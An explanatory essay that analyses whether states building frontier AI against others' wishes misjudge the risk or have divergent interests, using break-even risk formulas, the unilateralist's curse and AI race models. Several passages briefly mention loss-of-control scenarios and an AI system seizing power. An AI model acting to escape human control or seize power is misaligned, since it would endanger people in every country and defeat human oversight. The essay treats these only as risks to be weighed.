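# Honest misjudgment and divergent interests in states' unilateral decisions on frontier AI

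## Two reasons a state may build AI that others think too risky

A state makes a unilateral decision on frontier AI when it chooses to build or deploy a highly capable AI system without the consent of the other states that bear its effects. It may do so because it misjudges the danger, and would have held back with better information or reasoning. It may also see the danger exactly as its critics do and go ahead anyway, because it gains more, loses less or accepts a higher chance of disaster. Evidence may persuade a mistaken government to stop, but stopping one whose interests differ usually takes a bargain, a credible way for it to check on its rivals, or a threat.

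### Frontier AI and risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day and the systems built on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task) that matches or exceeds the most advanced current systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese institutions, similarly defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes as the technology improves.

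Few states can make these decisions. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent.

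The possible harms, by contrast, would be spread across countries. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a public cost because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields, but less advanced systems can also endanger other countries. The United Nations panel describes models that, within a few weeks of testing in 2026, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same ability, and the developers limited access to selected organisations. If one country had allowed a general release,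 everyone who runs that software would have shared the risk.

National law does not solve the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if everyone simply defers to national laws, the nation with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

Experts also have no agreed estimate of the danger. Some consider loss of control implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The World Internet Conference describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood, though its assessment leaves out military uses, where much of a state's gain over its rivals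 may lie. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said there is currently no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Two governments can therefore reach very different estimates without either being careless or dishonest.

### The break-even rule

A simple decision rule separates what a state believes from what it wants. Suppose that a state gains an amount B if it builds a system safely, and loses an amount L if building ends in catastrophe. Refraining counts as zero, so B and L measure how much better or worse off the state would be than if it had held back. Let p be the state's risk estimate, the probability it assigns to catastrophe if it builds. The expected value of building is then

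(1 − p)B − pL

and the state builds if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the condition

p < B/(B + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the state is indifferent between building and refraining. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The break-even risk is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as success is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

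B and L are payoffs, or what an outcome is worth to a particular state. They can include wealth, security and standing relative to rivals, and a government may or may not count foreigners' losses in L. The formula also assumes that the state decides by expected value alone. Real governments differ in risk tolerance, which is how high a probability of catastrophe they accept for a given gain. With B = 1 and L = 9, the formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 10 percent, but a cautious government might refuse any risk above 5 percent and a bold one might accept 20 percent.

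Setting the value of refraining at zero is a bigger simplification, since a state that holds back may still suffer if a rival goes ahead. Roussel and colleagues account for the rival. They set the value of a safe win at 1, measure the harm of losing control relative to it, and derive thresholds above which pausing is better for a state than racing. The thresholds depend on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the simpler rule here, a state facing that risk builds if it considers catastrophe less than about 5.7 times as bad as success is good.

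### The same conduct from different causes

Two invented countries, Arcadia and Ruritania, can each build the same system. At first their stakes are identical, with B = 1 and L = 9, so both have a break-even risk of 10 percent. Arcadia puts the risk at 5 percent, so its expected value from building is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and it builds. Ruritania puts the risk at 20 percent, so its expected value is 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00, and it does not build.

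Estimates this far apart are realistic. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51.4 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale, so the field is divided over whether the risk reaches a 10 percent threshold. Governments may also have seen different evidence. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and according to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share.

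Suppose the two governments exchange their evidence and settle on the average of their estimates, 12.5 percent. Building is now worth 0.875 − 1.125 = −0.25 to either country, and neither builds. If the pooled figure is closer to the truth, Arcadia's original decision was an honest error, meaning a wrong decision that better information or reasoning would have changed. This result depends partly on weighting the estimates equally. If Arcadia gave its own estimate more than two thirds of the weight, its revised figure would be below 10 percent and it would still build. And if further research showed that the risk was 5 percent, the mistake would be Ruritania's.

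Suppose instead that both countries put the risk at 12 percent from the start, but Arcadia would lose only 4 in a catastrophe while Ruritania would lose 9. Arcadia's break-even risk is now 20 percent. Building is worth 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.40 to Arcadia and 0.88 − 1.08 = −0.20 to Ruritania, so only Arcadia builds. Pooling their estimates changes nothing because they already agree on the risk. The two countries have divergent interests, meaning differences in payoffs or risk tolerance that would lead them to choose differently even if they agreed on every fact. A larger gain would have the same effect as a smaller loss. With L = 9 and B = 2.25, Arcadia's break-even risk would also be 20 percent.

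| | Same stakes, different estimates | Same estimate, different stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia's estimate and break-even risk | 5%, 10% | 12%, 20% |
| Ruritania's estimate and break-even risk | 20%, 10% | 12%, 10% |
| What an observer sees | Arcadia builds, Ruritania refrains | Arcadia builds, Ruritania refrains |
| Estimate after pooling | 12.5% | 12% |
| What happens after pooling | Neither builds | Arcadia still builds |

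An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell these situations apart. Arcadia's choice to build shows that its estimate is below its break-even risk, but that is true both with an estimate of 5 and a break-even risk of 10 and with an estimate of 12 and a break-even risk of 20. Outsiders can see neither the estimate nor the break-even risk.

Official explanations may not help much in telling the two reasons apart either. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect different estimates of what would serve the common good. Governments often say their vetoes serve the common good. The United States, for example, said it vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements because the resolution would impede peace talks. A government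 could give that kind of explanation whatever its motive.

Yet the right response depends on which of the hidden numbers differ. Sharing test results can be enough if only the estimates differ. If the stakes differ, Ruritania has to change what Arcadia gains or loses, for instance by offering compensation. Suppose Ruritania gets none of the benefit from Arcadia's system. A 12 percent chance of losing 9 then gives it an expected loss of 1.08, while building is worth only 0.40 to Arcadia. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, provided the two countries can measure their payoffs on a common scale and trust each other to keep the bargain.

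Evidence still has some use when stakes differ. If both countries believed the risk was 25 percent, neither would build, and at 8 percent both would. They would choose differently only if the agreed risk were between 10 and 20 percent. If they agreed on 12 percent, Ruritania could not stop Arcadia by explaining that risk more clearly. It would need evidence that the danger was much greater than either government had thought.

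### Selfish states can also be mistaken

A note in a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests that self-interested states can make errors of judgment, as well-meaning ones can. The paper is mainly about agents who all act for the common good, but who still act too often when any one of them can go ahead alone. According to the note, self-interested agents can make the wrong decision from the standpoint of the common good either because their own interest departs from it or because they overestimate how far the action serves their own interest.

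A state's interest can differ from the common good even when every state has the same stakes. Suppose again that B = 1 and L = 9 for both countries, and that they agree the risk is 8 percent. Building is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 to Arcadia, so it builds. But if Ruritania gets none of the gain, the two countries together stand to gain 1 and lose 18, so their joint break-even risk is 1/19, or about 5 percent, which is below the agreed 8 percent. Arcadia is right about the facts and its own advantage, but it ignores Ruritania's losses, and more evidence that the risk is 8 percent gives it no reason to count them.

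A state that overestimates its own interest in building is a different case. The Arcadia that builds on a risk estimate of 5 percent might care only about its own citizens. If the risk is really 12.5 percent, building is bad for those citizens, and their government would want to know. Its error is honest because it sincerely believes the estimate, whatever its aims.

States can misjudge their losses as well as the probability of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the cost they perceive. Perhaps Arcadia counts its loss as 4 because it expects a runaway system to do most of its damage abroad. If evidence showed that the damage at home would be as bad, its L would rise to 9 and its break-even risk would fall to 10 percent, so it would stop at an estimated risk of 12 percent. The apparent difference of interest would then have been an error, because a difference in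 payoffs is a real divergence only if it remains when states are better informed.

Well-intentioned governments can agree on every fact and still choose differently. One might accept a 20 percent risk for the sake of faster cures for disease, while another, equally concerned for humanity, refuses to put future generations at risk.

The two reasons therefore differ in whether better information would change the state's choice, and altruism has little to do with it. Even when a state is wrong about the danger, correcting the mistake may not change what it does. Suppose Arcadia has both the low estimate of 5 percent and the smaller loss of 4. Pooling raises its estimate to 12.5 percent, which is still below its break-even risk of 20 percent, so it builds anyway.

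A state's ministries, armed forces and companies may disagree about how risky an AI system is, and may stand to gain or lose different things from it. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, by the United Nations panel's count, and they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

There are four main views of what drives states' decisions. The first is that states misjudge the risk in good faith, and the most optimistic one goes ahead. The second is that their interests conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. The third is that states do not trust each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a trust dilemma in which each state would prefer to hold back if the others did too, and races only because it fears they will not. The fourth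 is that interests distort beliefs, so a government sincerely comes to believe a system is safe because it would benefit if that were true.

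## The view that states err in good faith

If an AI system escapes human control and does damage around the world, the state that built it suffers along with everyone else. No government gains from that outcome, whatever else it wants. On the first of the four views, a state that builds something others consider reckless has therefore most likely made a mistake. It has underestimated the danger or overestimated what it would gain, and would hold back if it saw the situation clearly.

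This could happen to well-meaning states, because the most optimistic of them acts while the others hesitate. It could also happen to selfish states that wrongly believe racing to build advanced AI serves their interests.

### The most optimistic state decides for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen reject the idea. One estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree. All twenty may sincerely want what is best for the world, but the nation with the highest estimate of the net benefit has decided for the rest.

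Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action based on its own estimate of the action's value, the group tends to take it too often. This is similar to what economists call the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

The model behind the argument is short. Let V* be the true value of an action for the common good, which may be positive or negative. None of the N agents knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, an agent goes wrong only when its error is larger than −V*, which is enough to push the estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single agent then correctly holds back with probability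 F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability that at least one acts wrongly is

1 − F(−V*)^N.

For AI, V* corresponds to the expected value (1 − p)B − pL from the break-even rule, calculated with the true risk and the whole world's gains and losses. A state that underestimates the risk p overestimates V*.

Suppose that V* = −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so one agent acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. The table shows what happens as the number of agents grows, and how much better they would do if they averaged their estimates and acted only when the average was positive.

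| Number of agents | Chance of a wrong action if each follows its own estimate | Chance if all follow the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | under 0.01% |

The chance that at least one nation approves a project remains high even when the project looks bad to nearly everyone. If cooling the planet is harmful enough that each of twenty nations has only a one in twenty chance of approving it, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent.

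Nobody in this model is selfish, and nobody leans towards action, since errors are as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines what happens, moves further from the truth.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. As a grazier, Austin had no reason to want that, so bringing them was probably an honest error.

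The curse can also block good projects. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, one state that wrongly thinks it is harmful can stop it. With five states and a treaty whose true value is +1, the same calculation gives a 58 percent chance that at least one refuses. An agreement to limit dangerous AI could fail this way even if every government wanted what was best for the world.

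### Pooling, caution and deference

Sharing data and reasoning is the obvious first remedy, and the last column of the table shows how well it can work. But it takes time, and the information may be dangerous to spread. For example, a state that has discovered how an AI model can attack software may not want to share the proof. Bostrom and colleagues say that people often still disagree about a project after thorough briefings and joint discussion. Robert Aumann's theorem that fully rational agents with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree is of limited help, because real decision-makers rarely start from the same beliefs.

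Agents can also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by demanding a higher estimate before they act. An agent's choice makes a difference only if every other agent has decided to hold back. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that each agent ask what the action is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest. For an agent whose estimate is v, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a true value V* proportional to

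P(V*) × f(v − V*) × F(v − V*)^(N−1).

Here P(V*) is the probability the agent gave to V* beforehand, and f measures how likely an error of the required size is. The last term is the probability that all the other estimates were below v.

In their worked example, the agents' prior for the true value, V*, is normal with mean zero and variance 1, and their errors have the same distribution. Two agents do best to act only on estimates above 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. A lone agent with an estimate of 0.54 would expect the true value to be about 0.27, because on average half of any estimate is error. If a second agent's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero, and the first agent has no reason to act.

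In the example, this extra caution prevents most of the wrong actions and few of the beneficial ones. If V* = −1 and four agents use the threshold of 1, the chance that at least one acts wrongly drops from 50 percent to 9 percent. If V* = +1, at least one of them still acts 94 percent of the time. But the agents must know roughly how many others could act and trust them to use the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do such calculations in practice, since the value of a real project seldom comes as a single number.

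Their other remedies let agents keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people act, cuts the chance of a wrong action when V* = −1 from 58 percent to 16 percent, the same as for a single agent. A majority vote among the five cuts it to about 3 percent. Agents who cannot hold a vote can try to guess its result. In a precedent from science, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

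States have fewer institutions to defer to than scientists do. Where no international law applies, deferring to national laws recreates the unilateralist's curse between nations.

A vote among states raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents may be unable to act only because they earlier judged the project a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out biases the vote towards the project's supporters. A vote among the few states that can build frontier AI would have this flaw and would ignore people elsewhere who bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a group of five nations in which four agree to respect the result and the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. They suggest it might be fair to exclude the fifth from the vote, but excluding it would not stop it from acting.

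### What rational agents would do

The unilateralist's curse, in its basic form, arises only when agents follow their own estimates and ignore what the others' restraint implies. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, and an online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, develops the point using a 1998 model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer.

Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. Publication is as likely to be good as bad. Each scientist has a favourable or unfavourable impression of it, and each impression is right 75 percent of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression knows that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are following their impressions, their silence means that all four impressions are unfavourable. Given those four impressions and her own, the chance that publication is good is only 1 in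 28, so she should stay silent too.

But if everyone reasons like this, nobody can infer anyone's impression from silence, so she may as well trust her own. The reasoning is consistent only if each scientist with a favourable impression publishes some of the time, which for fifteen scientists means about 15 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them publishes a harmful finding is then 43 percent, compared with 99 percent if all fifteen simply followed their impressions.

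Rational agents avoid near-certain disaster, but they still do badly. The fifteen scientists also fail to publish a beneficial finding 18 percent of the time. Counting both kinds of mistake, they go wrong in 30 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for one scientist deciding alone and less than 2 percent for a majority vote. If agents demand more confidence before acting, they take fewer harmful actions but miss more beneficial ones. Suppose agents want to be 90 percent sure before they act and their impressions are 95 percent accurate. In a large group, a harmful action happens about 4 percent of the time, but a beneficial one fails to happen about 45 percent of the time.

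Two agents get no protection in the 75 percent case. One favourable and one unfavourable impression cancel out, so an agent with a favourable impression who knows that the other has held back is at 50 percent again and has no reason to change its mind. Both can rationally follow their impressions, and if the action is harmful, at least one of them takes it 44 percent of the time. The two-agent case matters for AI because two countries have most of the capacity to build frontier systems.

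Evidence on whether real decision-makers reason this way is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues in which individual jurors adjusted for the effects of a unanimity rule, though the theory predicted the group verdicts less well, and a study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms bid very rationally in federal auctions. Laboratory subjects do worse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) uses data from Holt and Sherman, whose subjects made offers for an item when only the seller knew its value. In the version designed to produce the winner's curse, the average offer was 3.78, while a rational bidder would have offered about 3.00. Subjects offered too little in a version with the opposite trap, and almost exactly the right amount in a version with no trap. Their errors therefore came from failing to think through what the seller's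 acceptance would mean, not from a general tendency to overbid.

Governments deciding about frontier AI may be more like the laboratory subjects than the firms. A firm that bids in many auctions can learn from overpaying, but a government has little chance to learn from repeated catastrophes.

### Institutions and the record of lone actors

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already keeps the curse under control in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. International negotiations are slow and tedious, but they help control the curse between states by making governments exchange information and compare their estimates of the benefits.

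According to Armstrong, the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Data on rare disasters is so thin that people have to rely on models, which lead them to very different conclusions. Armstrong considered future AI, though not the AI of 2016, an example of all three. The lack of regulation has lasted. In a June working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that AI competition among companies and between the United States and China was not meaningfully regulated, and he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

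*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, raises a different objection, based on history. It lists people who did great good by defying the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably thought a leak would be harmful, so deferring to the group would have kept the papers secret.

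Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that the curse could have done good overall in the past by offsetting pressures to conform, such as excessive deference to authority. It could still do harm where those pressures are weak.

The historical examples are also weak evidence about states. Semmelweis, Tubman and Ellsberg were individuals acting against powerful institutions, while a government building a dangerous AI system is itself a powerful institution. Another of the essay's heroes, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, is famous for holding back when he treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. The essay also makes an exception for weapons technology, arguing that people understand its dangers well and that unilateral action by altruists is at most a minor factor. If frontier AI is like weapons technology in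 this respect, misguided benevolence may be a minor factor there too.

### Racing as a mistake about self-interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is bad for the racer, including the likely winner. AGI is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task. The argument does not assume that states are altruistic. If it is right, a selfish government that races has misjudged its own interest.

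They grant much of the case for racing, assuming that AGI is feasible soon, that rivals are pursuing it, and that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They then argue that speed increases several largely separate risks. An AI system might seize power, someone might misuse it, or a rival might start a war to prevent its completion. Rapid change could destabilise society, and competitive pressure might lead people to gradually hand over control to AI systems. Technical work to make AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the first of these risks.

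Racing also makes that technical work harder. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities also become much less useful, because a state that cannot risk falling behind gains little from learning that it should stop.

The prize may also be smaller than it looks. A decisive advantage might require a very large lead, which would be hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. As a warning, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of disaster between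 one in three and even.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by adjusting the payoffs to two states, A and B, one step at a time. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | A races alone | A holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
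| Reduce the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, A does better by racing whatever B does. In the third, A does better by racing if B races, and equally well either way if B holds back. A does better by holding back only in the last row, and only if B holds back too. So a government that accepted everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of AI would still not be making a mistake by racing in these tables, unless it also underestimated what cooperation could achieve.

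In the last row, a state that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so on these numbers it would be right to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They also wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems and the movement of talent between countries. By June 2026, Ferguson saw a barely controlled race between the two superpowers. If Ferguson is right, a government that expects its rival to race may have judged the situation correctly, and its problem is closer to the trust dilemma.

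A large enough catastrophe could make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. For two equally capable states, with low technological uncertainty and the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing, their model's formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if it considers catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It should pause even if the rival races once the ratio exceeds about 8.9. These thresholds assume that losing the race is worth nothing even if the winner's system is safe. If losing safely is worth 0.3 of a win, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

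By this standard, a state could race in error because it thought a catastrophe would be 5 times as bad as victory would be good, when it would really be 50 times as bad. It could also err by overestimating how much it would suffer from coming second. Many people would consider the loss of civilisation well over nine times as bad as any geopolitical victory would be good, which is perhaps the best argument that racing states are mistaken.

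But the result depends on the assumption that a state can make catastrophe less likely by holding back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose that if one state does not deploy AGI first, its rival will, with the same probability p of a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Going first is worth (1 − p) times the value of winning, minus pD. Waiting is worth (1 − p) times the value of coming second, minus the same pD. The catastrophe cancels out, and the difference is

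(1 − p) × (value of winning − value of coming second).

This is positive however large D is, as long as winning is better than coming second and catastrophe is not certain. Both states can therefore know that deployment has a negative expected value and still be right to want to go first. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as D grows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result for companies. In their model, firms in a large enough market race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

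In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the risk of catastrophe still matters to the choice between racing and pausing, because a cautious state may still win. Two equally matched states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they behave alike. A state that pauses while the other races still has about an 18 percent chance, with no risk of catastrophe if it wins. That figure seems plausible for a slow and careful programme, but much less so for a state that has stopped work altogether. Tan's assumption is also extreme, since a state that delays might use the time to persuade its rival, improve safety methods or see more evidence. Whether racing is a mistake depends largely on how much a single state's restraint reduces the total danger.

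In a comment on the online essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, Carl Shulman takes a position between these two. Shulman argues that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them, if they believed the risk was serious and made it a priority. But they would need to be far more convinced of the danger if they faced a foreign rival than if they had only their own companies to restrain. Better evidence could therefore still change their decisions.

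### A few states reading the same research

The basic model of the curse assumes that all the agents want the same thing and that V* is the same whoever acts. That is reasonable for cooling the planet with sulphate particles, which have much the same effect whichever country releases them. It describes AI competition poorly, because governments care a great deal about who builds the system. A project might have a positive value for the United States and a negative one for China even if both understood it perfectly. One reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* commented that if agents have different values, the model no longer implies that they will act too often.

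Even states that would lose equally in a catastrophe have different break-even risks if they would gain different amounts from success. Anyone who infers from the shared danger that a reckless state must be mistaken has to assume that the states' gains are also similar, or that the risk is far above every state's break-even point.

States' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because governments draw on much of the same science. More than 100 researchers from over 30 countries wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the online essay *The Selfish Moratorium*. Roussel and colleagues note that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The signatories included the United States and China.

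The curse weakens when states' errors are correlated. For two states and V* = −1, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 29 percent if their errors are independent, about 25 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and about 20 percent if it is 0.9. If the errors are identical, the chance is 16 percent, the same as for one state. The curse therefore adds at most 13 percentage points to the risk in this example. For two states with independent errors, it adds more when the action is less harmful, approaching 25 points as V* nears zero. It would also add more if many countries or companies could each build a dangerous system and relied on different evidence.

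Overlapping errors also make it less useful for states to compare estimates. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two estimates reduces the chance of a wrong action only from 20 percent to about 15 percent. States can still learn from each other where their evidence differs, for example if each has tested its own models in secret. But if the research they both rely on is too optimistic, both may build in good faith. They would then need new evidence about the AI systems to discover the mistake.

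## The view that states have conflicting interests

No state wants a catastrophe, but building a powerful AI system is a gamble, and states can agree on the odds while disagreeing about whether to take it. On this view, a state that builds a system others consider too dangerous has usually understood the risk, and goes ahead because the gamble is better for that state than for the others.

A state may have more to gain from winning than other states do. More of the harm may fall on foreigners, whose losses the state does not count. Or it may accept a higher risk than other states would for the same gain.

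### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a failed AI system would cause 90 units of harm worldwide, while a successful one would bring its builder 10 units of benefit. By the break-even rule, a state that counted all the harm would build only if the risk of failure were below 10 percent. A state that suffered a third of the harm and ignored the rest would accept a risk of up to 25 percent. One that suffered a tenth would accept up to 53 percent.

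This reasoning applies best to limited disasters, such as a wave of cyberattacks that hits some countries harder than others. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the fact that other countries share a state's fate does not reduce its own loss. States then differ mainly in what they would gain and how much risk they tolerate.

The twenty nations in the earlier example could each cool the planet with sulphate particles, and they differed only in their estimates. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) uses the same technology to show a conflict of interest. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to free-ride on the cuts others make. Reflective particles would cost perhaps only eight billion dollars a year, which a single medium-sized economy could pay. The state that wants the most cooling can therefore supply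 it alone, and every other state has to live with the result. Weitzman calls this a "free driver" problem.

For example, suppose five nations agree on the effects of releasing particles that cool the planet, but because their climates differ, they want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 degree of cooling. If nobody stops the nation that wants 1 degree, the planet cools by 1 degree. More information would not resolve their disagreement, because none of them has made a mistake.

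Weitzman proposes a vote in which any increase in cooling needs a supermajority. The required share depends on how much worse it is to cool too much than too little. If each degree too much does three times as much harm as each degree too little, an increase should need the support of three quarters of the nations. The five nations would then stop at 0.2 degrees, and the one that wanted 1 degree would have to obey. In Weitzman's model, which makes strong assumptions, this rule gives the best overall outcome without compensation payments.

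Frontier AI costs far more than the fleet of aircraft needed for solar geoengineering, so fewer states could become free drivers, meaning states that act alone and impose the effects on everyone. States can also benefit from getting ahead of others in AI, which gives cautious states a reason to imitate the most eager one.

### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

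In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 1 percent of v is less than the 10 percent gain in consumption, so society should stop when

v = 10% / 1% = 10.

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. At γ = 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 percent. At γ = 2, v reaches 10 after four and a half years.

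Jones also considers a one-off gamble, in which society faces the whole risk of extinction at once and growth then continues at 10 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each model, and in the second model if AI also halves the death rate.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Accepted risk, yearly gamble | Accepted risk, one-off gamble | One-off gamble, death rate halved |
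|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-off model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 2% | 27% |

Two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of more than ten in the risk they would accept. The prospect of longer lives makes a large difference to that risk because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not quickly lose their value. Someone who hopes to live to 200 instead of 100 has a strong reason to accept the risks of AI.

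Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a version where AI immediately makes consumption unlimited and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives.

Wealth matters too, because poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so, as Jones points out, should be more willing to gamble. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 2 percent a year, so that a country should stop using AI when its v reaches 5. The United States, with v at 6, should not start. But in a country with half of American consumption per person, Jones's formula with γ = 2 puts v at only 2.5. That country should use AI for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of ending the world for everyone, including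 Americans.

Jones says the yearly risks are made up for illustration. The models contain no rival, and they assume that a single planner weighs everyone's welfare equally, which leaves out conflicts between leaders and the people they govern.

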